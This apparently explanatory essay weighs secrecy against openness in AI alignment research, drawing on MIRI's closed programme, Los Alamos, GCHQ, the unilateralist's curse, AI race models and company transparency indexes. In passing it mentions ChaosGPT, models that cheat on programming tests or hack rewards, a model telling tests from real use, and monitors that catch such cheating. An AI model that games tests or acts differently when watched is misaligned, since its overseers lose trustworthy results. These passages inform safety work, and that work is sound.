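Suppose Ben, an alignment researcher, thinks of a way to make training cheaper. He gives it a 50% chance of working, is 90% sure that nobody else has thought of it, and expects that nobody else will for three years. He decides to tell no one, because he estimates that sharing it would bring cheaper training forward by about 16 months on average (0.5 × 0.9 × 36).

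A colleague who has trained large models would have put the chances at 5% and 20%, and the time until rediscovery at six months. That gives 0.05 × 0.2 × 6 months, or about two days. Ben's estimate is 270 times hers, although none of his three numbers is more than ten times hers. People who are moderately overconfident about each step can greatly overestimate the danger. Two days is also only the effect on one advance, and the arrival of AGI would shift by less because it depends on many other things.

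The second number should be the chance that nobody else has the idea, assuming the idea works. This chance is usually lower than it first seems. Ana's idea, for example, looked new only because others had tried and dropped it.

The formula also assumes that people act on an idea once they hear it, but several of Leake's critics thought they mostly don't. Researchers see far more ideas than they can test, but they lack knowledge of which ones work. By this reasoning, Ben would speed up AI much more by publishing a successful large experiment than by mentioning his idea over lunch.

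Publishing everything may be unsafe even if the estimated effect of a typical idea is small. If 1,000 researchers each share an idea with an expected acceleration of 0.06 months, the total is 60 months. If one of those ideas is a breakthrough that nobody else would have found for five years, it adds another 60 months. Real effects wouldn't add up this neatly, but a few ideas could account for much of the harm. One of Leake's critics acknowledged this possibility and noted that it would make the lack of past examples less reassuring. He still wanted some argument that alignment researchers are likely to have such ideas.

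The same approach works for experiments on existing models. In 2023, someone set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. A participant in another discussion argued that evaluators should test this kind of agent under controlled conditions before a new model's release, since members of the public will soon try it anyway. This argument doesn't cover building a better version that nobody else would have attempted. He admitted there is a gray area, because evaluators can't know in advance what other people will try.

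### Christiano's estimates

Christiano estimated the size of some of these effects in the 2023 post about the evaluation team that led to his exchange with Habryka. He was mostly considering knowledge about performance, such as test results and descriptions of what language-model agents did well or badly. He also included small improvements to agent design when evaluators couldn't easily describe their results without revealing those improvements.

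Christiano first considered the worry that sharing would speed up progress on agents. In 2023, companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models and much less in the programs that turn models into agents, so many improvements to those programs were still easy to find. Finding them then would leave fewer to find later, when investment would be higher and progress more dangerous. Christiano guessed that for each day AI sped up in this way, later progress would be slower by about half a day.

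He also guessed that a day later on is worth about two days now, because alignment researchers will be able to study systems much closer to the ones they worry about and governments will pay more attention. By his estimates, the world would lose one day now and gain half a day later, which would cancel out.

Both guesses were rough. Christiano was sympathetic to any value from 0 to 0.9 for the share of a day that comes back, and he thought a later day might often be worth much more than two days now. The table shows the net effect of one day of acceleration, measured in days at their present value.

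| Share of a day returned later | If a later day is worth 1 day now | If it is worth 2 | If it is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.5 | +2 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

With Christiano's own value for a later day, the result ranges from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days, so acceleration could be clearly bad or clearly good. He concluded that he was unsure whether it was good or bad overall, and he strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up agents as a way to improve safety.

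The share also can't be high for every kind of progress. If all AI research moved forward by a day, AGI would arrive exactly one day earlier, and none of that day would be regained later. Christiano therefore expected a positive share for neglected areas and a negative one for some others, such as better and more plentiful computer chips. Developers have since invested heavily in agents, so by his reasoning the share for agents should be lower today than in 2023.

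He also estimated that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are five to ten times as large as the harm from the acceleration it causes. He called this a wild guess. He thought a realistic improvement in people's understanding of AI could reduce the risk by tens of percent. A company that underestimates its model won't protect it well enough against theft. It may also assume that the model can't tell a test from real use, and so trust test results that it shouldn't. Governments are unlikely to act on dangers they don't know about.

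As for the harm of sharing, he thought published evaluations would mainly inform outsiders, and that the people advancing AI fastest would learn the least because they work with the models every day. Those people were also already investing so heavily that a little more enthusiasm would hardly matter. He was also suspicious of how many things people blame for speeding up AI, including new ideas, new researchers, media coverage and popular products. When he added up the effects that the most worried people claimed for each, the total far exceeded all of the variation in the pace of progress.

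Christiano didn't show how he arrived at five to ten, but the ratio probably depends on how much of the lost time is regained later. Suppose he assumed that 0.4 of each day is regained and that a later day is worth two earlier ones. Each day of acceleration would then mean a net loss of 0.2 days, and benefits five to ten times as large would be worth one to two days. If no time is regained, the loss rises to a full day, and the same benefits are only one to two times the loss. Sharing would still be no worse than silence, but there would be little room for error in the other guesses.

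One reader who was much less sure about the safety of agents thought better public understanding was enough of a benefit to justify publishing a good deal. He still wanted evaluators to be very careful with anything that might reveal how to make models more capable. Christiano's estimates don't support publishing such information, except for the small details that come out with the test results.

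### When one person can publish for everyone

These estimates assume that one person decides whether to publish. Often several people know the same thing, and any of them can make it public.

Suppose ten people independently have the same idea, which would do harm if it got out. All of them want to do good, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the idea safe and publishing it. The chance that all ten judge it correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so there is a 65% chance that somebody publishes. With 50 people, that chance is over 99%. In general, if N people each have a probability p of making the mistake, the chance of release is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

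Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so before him, but it took only one person who thought a few rabbits would do little harm.

The curse can occur even when nobody is selfish or biased. If as many people are too cautious as too bold, the boldest person still decides for everyone. But people's errors must be at least partly independent. If all ten researchers learned what is dangerous from the same three blog posts, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance of release will be closer to 10%.

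Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They could share their information and reasoning, though this is awkward when the dispute is about whether to share that information. They could also demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the paper's model, the true value of an action and people's errors about it both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, that person should go ahead whenever they estimate that the action has positive value. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1.

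They could also defer to the group, for instance by voting. In the example of the ten researchers, a majority would wrongly vote for release only if at least six made the same mistake, and the chance of that is about one in 7,000. If they can't hold a vote without spreading the idea, each can try to imagine how it would go and follow the likely result.

When anyone can block publication, the same arithmetic leads to too much secrecy. Suppose ten people work on a safe and useful idea, any of them can insist on secrecy, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. The chance that the idea stays secret is then 65%. A rule that always lets the most worried person decide therefore replaces a bias toward disclosure with a bias toward secrecy.

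Bostrom and colleagues admit they aren't sure that applying their principle in the past would have made things better, because many important advances came from people who defied their peers. Their main reply is that people in the past were often too deferential, so the unilateralist's curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. They also suggest that we may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their admission against them.

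Their reply means that the right advice depends on what a group already does. Academic machine learning rewards people for publishing first, so a researcher there probably needs more restraint, while a LessWrong user whose peers already discourage talk about capabilities may need less. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that their principle would make matters worse in a group that is already too reluctant to act.

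One person's silence also does the least good when the curse is worst. If one of the ten researchers resolves never to publish, the chance of release falls only from 65% to 61%. That researcher can lower it much further only by persuading most of the others to stay silent too, which is hard to do without discussing the idea with them. Leake would still call one person's silence a step in the right direction, but the small reduction in risk may not justify losing useful criticism.

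### Openness in a race

If companies share information and learn that their AI capabilities are nearly level, each may skip safety work to get ahead. Secrecy can have the same effect, because a company that doesn't know its rivals' capabilities may wrongly believe that it is behind and skip safety work to catch up.

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of a race to develop AI. Developers choose how much safety to give up for better performance. The most capable developer always wins, and only the winner's choices affect the risk of disaster. Knowing that a rival is close is dangerous in this model, because even a tiny advantage decides the result.

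Emery-Xu, Park and Trager changed both of those assumptions. Their model has a "decisiveness" parameter that sets how reliably the more capable developer wins. At zero, every developer has the same chance of winning regardless of effort. As it rises, a lead in capability improves a developer's chance of winning by more.

In a simplified example, two equally capable companies each have a 50% chance of winning a race for a prize they value at 100. If the winner has cut corners, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If luck plays a large part, so that cutting corners raises a company's chance of winning only to 52%, its expected payoff falls from 50 to 0.52 × 0.9 × 100, or about 47, and it has no reason to cut corners. But if the slightest advantage guarantees victory, a company that cuts corners while its rival doesn't can expect 90. The rival will then cut corners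 too, and each can expect only 45, compared with 50 if neither had done so.

In the full model, the race is perfectly safe at low decisiveness, whatever the developers know about each other. As decisiveness rises, the race is at first most dangerous when each developer knows only its own capability, so it is better for developers to reveal how capable they are. Public knowledge of capabilities becomes the most dangerous only when the race is highly decisive.

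The model also lets the losing developer's choices affect the risk, which has two opposing effects. Developers that are behind become more careful, since their choices matter even if they lose. But each developer bears less of the responsibility for its own safety, as when countries leave it to each other to cut carbon emissions. The second effect is stronger, so total risk goes up.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge of capabilities seems beneficial, at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. They note that leading AI companies published capabilities results while investing significantly in safety, which the 2016 model would not predict. But they warn against relying heavily on any one model, including theirs. AI development could become more decisive over time, for example if a company with a small lead used its own AI systems to pull further ahead. Openness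 that was safe early in the race might then become dangerous.

Both models deal with knowledge of how capable other developers are, but not with the publication of a method that makes everyone more capable. They are therefore much more relevant to performance knowledge than to improvement knowledge.

Evaluators can also publish test results in a form that gives companies less to compete over. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, one reader worried that companies would compete on the evaluation team's dangerous-capability tests to show that they had the best model. He suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. A member of the team replied that they had so far published only how many of the agents completed each task, which already made it harder to compare companies' models.

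## How research done in secret has fared

Most estimates of the harm secrecy does are guesses, but some groups have worked in secret, and economists have studied others whose access to knowledge suddenly changed. These cases test the third step of the argument against silence, that a group reasons worse when it cannot discuss what it needs to know. MIRI is the closest case, because it did alignment research and made it private partly because it feared speeding up AI.

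### Why MIRI closed its research

In November 2018, Nate Soares announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, no prominent AI research group had previously stopped publishing all its findings.

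The policy mainly affected a programme that MIRI had begun in 2017. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. This works well, but it produces systems whose inner workings nobody designed. MIRI hoped to find a different foundation for AI that people could understand and direct from the start. Its staff wrote software to test their ideas and kept the technical details secret.

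Soares called the aim of this work "deconfusion", which meant being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. When he was ten, he wondered what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of "8 plus infinity equals infinity". The best mathematicians of 1700 would have been confused by this too, but a student today can learn the concepts that clear it up. He thought researchers were still similarly confused about ideas such as "aiming" an AI system.

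MIRI worried that a deep insight of this kind might later help capabilities researchers, as probability theory did. But Soares put particular weight on how this worry affected MIRI's own researchers. They flinched away from ideas that might speed up AI. Working out the consequences of each idea took effort, so they tended to avoid the whole area, which he suspected contained most of the insights MIRI was looking for. At MIRI retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, people reported thinking more freely and getting further in their brainstorming. A closed organisation could let researchers have an idea and discuss it with colleagues before deciding whether it was safe to publish.

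MIRI argued that keeping its research private would, among other things, let its researchers say more to each other. If that works, a rule against publishing can reduce the self-censorship that critics of secrecy complain about, at least for people inside the organization.

Soares also had practical reasons for secrecy. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders takes time. He didn't think outsiders would get much from them. He compared such ideas to the notes of Michael Faraday, who discovered many electromagnetic effects and described them over hundreds of pages. Most scientists could skip those pages and wait until James Clerk Maxwell had condensed them into a few equations.

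The comparison supports secrecy less than Soares suggests. Maxwell could condense Faraday's work because he had read it. Maxwell was a generation younger and worked elsewhere, and Faraday could hardly have known in advance that he was the right person to tell.

MIRI expected its secrecy policy to make it harder to attract researchers and to try out working with them. It would get less feedback from visitors and from scientists elsewhere, and it would lose the chance to speed up other people's work by sharing insights early. Donors would find it harder to judge what they were funding, and keeping secrets would cause friction and extra administration. Soares expected these drawbacks to be substantial but still predicted that the policy would make MIRI's research significantly faster overall.

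Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that it was useful for somebody to try this, if only because it would generate data about the consequences.

### What happened to the closed programme

The first results came two years later, when Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Part of the problem was that they thought the work was moving too slowly to be finished before AGI arrived. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the programme, and others looked for something new.

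In 2024 MIRI announced that it would probably prioritize policy and public communication over research. It had come to think that alignment researchers anywhere were very unlikely to succeed in time, and politicians and the public had taken AI risk more seriously than it expected.

Secrecy was predicted to hurt funding, but closing its research didn't scare off MIRI's largest donors, at least at first. By December 2020 MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation. It expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million and saw no need for its usual winter fundraiser. Smaller donors may be harder to convince. In the discussion of *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), one reader asked for a list of recent outputs and budgets, and argued that withholding most of the work was a poor way to raise money from the public.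 A MIRI employee replied that secrecy wasn't the reason for the missing list.

One failure isn't enough evidence that secrecy ruined the programme. Soares didn't know whether it failed because MIRI had carried out the work badly, because the subject was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. If the work was done badly, secrecy might have contributed, since an outsider could have spotted a mistake. If the theory was wrong, the programme would probably have failed in public too.

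Ambitious research also usually fails, so the failure of one secret project is only weak evidence that secrecy does harm. Suppose secrecy halves the chance of success for a project like this one, from 5% to 2.5%. A secret project would then fail 97.5% of the time and an open one 95% of the time. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that secrecy halves the chance of success or makes no difference should, after seeing one secret project fail, raise the probability that it halves the chance from 50% to 50.6%.

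It is hard to judge the effect of secrecy by comparing MIRI with alignment researchers who published. MIRI's leaders were just as pessimistic about most of the published proposals, so by their standards open research was failing too. Someone who rejects those standards needs another way to judge the secret work, which they can't see.

MIRI itself offers a slightly better comparison, because it kept publishing some of its theory of idealized decision-makers. The employee in the fundraiser discussion called that work "a slam dunk" whose ideas became foundational in the field. The same person said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021, which may have been part of the 2017 programme, was the right bet but produced "(essentially) nothing". This favours the open work, but it is one insider's opinion about projects on different problems. The push was also unlikely to succeed from the start,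 whether or not it was kept secret.

One participant in a LessWrong discussion thought MIRI lost very little useful criticism by working in secret, because few outsiders had checked its work when it was public. Those who did, such as Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, mostly said that they didn't see why it would succeed, and they were unlikely to prove that it couldn't. That seems a fair description of the years before 2018. But it is useful to know that several capable people don't see why a plan would work before spending three years on it.

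Other researchers also lost the chance to learn from the failure. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that, for some areas of research, nobody outside MIRI really knows what it tried or how it turned out. A student who wants to replace gradient descent with something more transparent could now spend years repeating MIRI's mistakes. The data Clark hoped for has also been thin, because outsiders know that the programme ended but very little about how.

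### When secrecy reaches inside the team

MIRI's best argument for keeping its research secret assumed that people inside the organization could talk to each other, but two accounts by former insiders suggest that sometimes they couldn't.

Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, writes in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that the organisation told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have had to reveal that it existed. Researchers were supposed to tell an executive about their projects, and the executive could introduce people working on similar things. This is a personal recollection from before the 2018 announcement, and a colleague has disputed parts of her wider account. If her recollection is accurate, two researchers who each had half of a solution would have learned of each other's work only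 if the executive saw that the halves fitted together.

The other account is *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), in which Kwa describes a small project that ran from September 2022 to September 2023, separately from the 2017 programme. The team started with three people, including Kwa, and doubled in size. Soares mentored the team, which tried to understand idealized forms of goal-directed thinking.

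According to Kwa, Soares didn't tell the team most of his detailed views about how intelligence works, because those views were too close to capabilities insights. Soares saw some benefit in sharing them, but he thought a good team could manage without them and that this team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk. Kwa isn't sure that full access would have saved the project, but he thinks it would have helped.

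The team was also reluctant to talk to outsiders. Its members could share their own ideas freely but believed they needed approval to share any that came from Soares. Since the project was meant to help them absorb his way of thinking, they could rarely say whose idea was whose. Before sharing anything, they would have had to work out which ideas had led to which others, so they mostly kept their ideas to themselves.

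Soares remembers the rule differently. He says the agreement left such decisions to the judgement of Vivek Hebbar, another team member, and that he may not have made this clear to everyone else. The team seems to have followed a stricter rule than he intended. This can easily happen with secrecy, because people who are unsure what they may say are likely to say nothing, so nobody corrects them.

The team feared that Soares's way of thinking would spread through the alignment community to OpenAI and speed up capabilities there. Kwa later put the chance that it was useful for capabilities at all at roughly 15%. If it was useful, he put the chance that it would spread at roughly 15% if the team was careful, and 50% if the team talked to many people without publishing. The overall risk is then about 2% in the first case and 8% in the second. While the project was running, he would have put the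 chance that it was useful at 45%, which triples both risks.

Kwa came to think the team had been too cautious, because it was stuck and so probably had no dangerous ideas, and it badly needed advice. Towards the end, the researcher Buck Shlegeris pointed out enough problems that Kwa says he would have left earlier had he known about them. The main problem, which is the kind Ana's colleague could have pointed out to her, was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for it to find easy results that everyone else had missed.

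The members disagree about how much secrecy mattered. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, found the rules basically reasonable. He agrees that the project failed to solve any part of alignment, but says he learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. Peter Barnett thinks the team repeatedly lost months on work that Soares considered unpromising, but blames this on Soares's mentoring. Kwa also mentions that the team was inexperienced and met Soares on an odd schedule, for about four hours a day during one week in six.

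### Los Alamos

Research done in secret can succeed. The Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb in about three years while hiding the work from the public and its purpose from most of its staff. General Leslie Groves, who ran it for the US Army, wanted people to know only what their jobs required. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, thousands of workers operated machines that separated uranium without knowing what their work was for.

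At Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, the scientists resisted this policy. Edward Condon, the deputy director, resigned within weeks of arriving in 1943, largely because of the security rules. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, held a weekly colloquium where scientific staff heard about progress and problems across the laboratory. Groves disliked the colloquium but tolerated it. The army concentrated instead on keeping information from leaving the laboratory. Censors read the mail, and scientists couldn't tell even their families what they were building.

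Because of this arrangement, specialists could quickly learn when someone else's result affected their own work. In 1944, Emilio Segrè's group found that plutonium made in reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for the planned design, which fired one piece of plutonium into another. The neutrons would have started the reaction too early, and the bomb would have blown itself apart with little effect. That summer Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around a different design, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. If the laboratory had been divided into sealed compartments, its scientists might have taken much longer to realise that Segrè's result ruled out another group's design.

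The physicist Richard Feynman recalled being put in charge of a group of young soldiers who did calculations on punched-card machines and hadn't been told what the numbers meant. They had completed three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got the army's permission for Feynman to explain the project to them, they completed nine problems in three months, nine times the previous rate. They also invented better methods, which is hard to do without knowing what the methods are for. This wasn't a controlled experiment, since the soldiers had also had nine months of practice.

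Feynman's other story, about Oak Ridge, is closer to alignment because it concerns safety. The plant's managers knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and made sure never to store that much in one place. They thought this made an accidental chain reaction impossible. But water slows neutrons, which makes them far more effective, so a much smaller amount of uranium can be dangerous when dissolved in water. The army had not told the plant this. Segrè noticed the danger on a visit, when he saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution. Los Alamos then sent Feynman to explain the physics and told him to say that the laboratory couldn't take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood how it worked. Once the engineers understood, they redesigned the plant.

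The people responsible for safety at Oak Ridge lacked a fact about how the hazard worked, and they couldn't ask about it because they didn't know they lacked it.

Free discussion inside Los Alamos carried a security risk. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who could attend the colloquium, passed a detailed description of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two. Stricter compartments might have limited what Fuchs knew, but might also have delayed the American bomb.

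Withholding research on nuclear fission had mixed results. From 1939, Leo Szilard urged physicists outside Germany to hold back their papers on the subject. Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, got a discouraging result, and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians dispute how much the missing paper contributed to this. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

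### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which an enemy could intercept. Public-key cryptography removes this risk because the recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and never shares the key that unlocks it.

Researchers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography first. James Ellis, an engineer there, showed by 1970 that it was possible in principle, but he couldn't find a practical system. GCHQ's mathematicians looked for one for several years without success. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, who had studied number theory and had just joined the agency, heard about the problem from a colleague. He solved it in one evening at home, where security rules forbade him to write anything down.

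A small example shows how easily another mathematician could check the method. The recipient multiplies two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, and publishes the result, 33, along with an exponent, 3. To send the message "4", you work out 4³ = 64, divide by 33, and send the remainder, 31. The recipient works out 31⁷, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. To find the exponent 7, you need to know the two primes. Factoring 33 is easy, but nobody knows how to factor the enormous numbers in real keys fast enough with today's computers.

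In 1974, Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, found a related way for two people to agree on a secret key over a public channel. GCHQ told its American counterpart, the NSA, but didn't use either method. Both were slow and expensive on the computers of the time, and some staff doubted that such a new kind of system was safe.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, then independently came up with the idea and published it in 1976. Within a year, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT had read about it and found essentially the same method as Cocks. Researchers around the world spent the following decades attacking the method and learning which keys were too weak. They also developed digital signatures, which let people prove who sent a message and which GCHQ's researchers had missed. By the late 1990s, web browsers relied on public-key cryptography to protect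 credit card numbers. GCHQ revealed its own work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

The two histories are unusually good to compare because both groups solved the same problem. Ellis could discuss it only with people who had security clearance, and almost four years passed before it reached someone who could solve it. After Diffie and Hellman published the problem, that took less than a year. Luck played a large part in both cases, and computers were improving, so we shouldn't read too much into the difference. But the advantage of publishing is clear enough, because Diffie and Hellman could reach people they had never heard of, while Ellis had to wait for the right number theorist to take a job at GCHQ.

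Publishing mattered even more after someone had devised a code. A few mathematicians can confirm on paper that a code decrypts messages correctly, but not that nobody will ever break it. The best available evidence of its security is that many skilled outsiders have tried to break it for years and failed. People also need to look for ways that claims about an AI system's safety could be wrong.

The GCHQ case still offers some support for secrecy. If Cocks had published in 1973, the method would have been public three or four years sooner. The delay was a waste because the method turned out to be so useful, but a similar delay might be worthwhile for a dangerous idea. As critics of secrecy would expect, the delay was also limited, because people with no access to GCHQ's work found the same method.

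### Measured effects of closing and opening access

The outcome of a single project depends too much on luck to show how secrecy affects research, so economists have looked for events that changed scientists' access to knowledge for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work.

One such event was the outbreak of the First World War, which split science into an Allied camp, including Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied this split in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*. Journals from the other side arrived late or not at all, and conferences excluded scientists from enemy countries. After the war, Allied scientists prolonged the split by organising a boycott. This cut them off from German scientists, who had won more than 40% of the pre-war Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry.

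The team collected more than 60,000 records of university professors and the papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. After 1914, the share of citations that went to recent work from the other camp fell by about 85%, relative to citations of work from home. It seems that scientists didn't know about the new work. If they had been refusing to cite their enemies out of patriotism, citations of the other camp's prewar papers should have fallen in the same way, and they didn't.

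To find out whether this made them less productive, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on the other camp's best research with those who had relied on research from their own country. American biochemists, for example, had relied heavily on research from the Central countries, while American biologists had relied more on American work. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers in top journals fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Scientists who had lost access to the best foreign research also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

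The war could have caused this in other ways, for example by killing more biochemists or putting them to work on poison gas. The team checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found no sign that the scientists who had relied on foreign research died in unusual numbers. The results also held when the team left out chemists, who were the most involved in weapons.

The damage was at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. The more productive half of scientists also lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the less productive half. So in alignment, withholding only the few most important ideas could do damage far out of proportion to their number, and the strongest researchers would lose the most.

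*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) examined the opposite change, in research on laboratory mice. The chemical company DuPont held patents on methods for engineering mice, including a type that readily develops cancer, and its terms made the methods expensive and awkward for academics to use. In 1998 and 1999 it signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that, according to the American Economic Association, dramatically reduced the cost of using these methods. The study compared research that built on the affected mice with research on other engineered mice, before and after the agreements.

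This method is called difference-in-differences. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an affected mouse led to 10 new papers a year before the agreements and 16 afterwards, while an unaffected mouse went from 10 to 12. The increase for the unaffected mouse suggests that 2 of the extra 6 papers would have appeared anyway, so researchers would attribute the other 4 to the agreements. An early version of the study reports a significant rise in follow-on research. In the published version, Murray and colleagues found that new researchers entered the field and that scientists explored more varied lines of work. They also found no drop in the creation of new engineered mice, although you might expect one if people invent less when they have less control over their inventions.

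Scientists could read all about the mice, but the cost of using them still narrowed what people tried. This suggests that alignment researchers need access to systems as well as knowledge about them. However, Tamsin Leake could use the same result to argue for secrecy, because if openness brings in new people who take an idea in directions its discoverer never considered, some of those directions will make AI more capable.

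The economist Daniel Gross studied the secrecy orders that the US Patent Office issued for more than 11,000 patent applications during the Second World War, many in fields such as radar and electronics. An inventor who received an order couldn't disclose the invention or apply for a patent abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders at the end of the war. Gross found that affected companies moved their patenting away from the fields where they had received orders, and that this shift lasted until at least 1960. Secrecy also slowed the commercial use of the inventions and reduced later work that built on them. But the orders do seem to have achieved their purpose of keeping sensitive technology out of public view.

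These studies are better evidence for the third step than anything from MIRI, because they cover thousands of scientists and inventions and include comparison groups. But they mostly measure output, and a group can publish fewer papers without reasoning any worse. They also don't show whether secrecy did more good than harm, since a government wants its enemy's progress in radar to slow.

### What the successes had that alignment lacks

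The secret projects differed in who could talk, what they were trying to do, and how they could tell whether they were succeeding.

| Project | Who could talk | Goal | Ways to check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2017 programme | MIRI staff | Become less confused about AI | Mostly abstract argument | Largely failed |
| Los Alamos | Scientific staff of the whole laboratory | A working bomb | Experiments on parts, then a full test | Succeeded in about two years |
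| GCHQ | Staff with clearance, and the NSA | Codes without a shared secret key | Mathematics on paper | Discovered but not used |
| Open cryptography | Anyone | The same | Mathematics, then years of attacks by strangers | Used worldwide |

Los Alamos and GCHQ both had a goal that everyone involved could state in a sentence. By contrast, Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI was still confused about how to name the alignment problem precisely. Some practical alignment tasks are much clearer. A team building a monitor to catch a model that cheats on programming tests can plant examples of cheating and count how many the monitor finds. Such a team could probably make good progress in secret.

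Feedback from experiments partly substitutes for criticism. A physicist whose colleagues are all wrong in the same way will find out when the experiment fails. A team that relies on abstract argument has only its colleagues to correct it, so it loses more when secrecy reduces their number. Secrecy is therefore a particular problem for theoretical work, even though theorists least need details about existing AI systems.

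Nobody can safely run a full test of whether a system much more capable than people will stay aligned, but alignment research may still succeed without one. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima had never had a full test. The scientists trusted it because they had tested its parts and had a theory, built mostly on published physics, that let them predict how the parts would behave together. Alignment researchers can test parts, but they have no comparable theory.

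The size of a closed group matters too. Los Alamos brought together many of the world's best physicists, so a scientist with a question could usually find someone there who knew the answer. Alignment researchers are scattered across rival companies, universities and small non-profits. Among 100 researchers who can all talk to each other, there are 4,950 pairs who might help each other. If they work in ten closed groups of ten, only 450 of those pairs (9%) can talk. Two closed groups of 50 would keep about half. Secrecy between a few large groups therefore does much less damage than secrecy between many small ones, though a leak is more likely in a large group.

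The timing of secrecy may also matter. The secret work at Los Alamos began after physicists had worked out the basic science in public. MIRI planned roughly the reverse, keeping its early, confused ideas private and perhaps releasing them once they were clear. Kwa suggests that a project like his should start in public and go private once it begins to produce impressive results, because he thinks a breakthrough is unlikely to arrive all at once. But if Soares is right that nobody can tell early which insights will matter, other people may already have the important steps by the time the results look impressive.

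## What AI companies keep secret and what outside researchers can still do

The second step of the argument against silence is that alignment researchers cannot discuss capabilities openly. When MIRI closed its research in 2018, its researchers chose not to share their own ideas. In 2026 the bigger obstacle is that most alignment researchers don't have the knowledge to share. A university researcher can't reveal how OpenAI's next model works, because OpenAI hasn't told them. Most of the people who do know are employees who are obliged to keep it confidential, whatever they think about exfohazards.

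### What developers disclose

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its number of layers and the mixture of text it learned from. The company's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave none of this, citing competition and safety. Most developers of closed models now withhold much the same information.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 pieces of information they could publish. The average score was 41, down from 58 the year before. It fell partly because the researchers replaced many of the questions and made some harder. Only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it didn't.

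Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models after release. Six of them, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero for information about the model itself. That score overstates their secrecy, because one of the questions combines a model's size and architecture with things any user can see, such as whether it accepts images, and a company that disclosed only the visible things could still get no credit.

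Companies share information about their models' performance more freely than anything else, but they usually don't publish enough for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good score comes from training on the answers.

System cards, the documents that companies publish alongside new models, are similarly uneven. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, reports many tests of dangerous capabilities but describes the training data only in broad terms, as public internet text and material from partners, users and human trainers. It states that the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning, but omits which tasks they were trained on and how often the scoring was faulty, both of which someone trying to prevent reward hacking needs to know.

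Sometimes a company can't explain its own model's behaviour without referring to things that outsiders can't see. Anthropic reviewed a set of cybersecurity incidents involving its models and could not find a single root cause. It found that what it calls biased reasoning had become less common in its later models, and it suspects that newer training environments are the reason. The natural way to check is to train one copy of a model in the old environments and another in the new ones, which only Anthropic can do.

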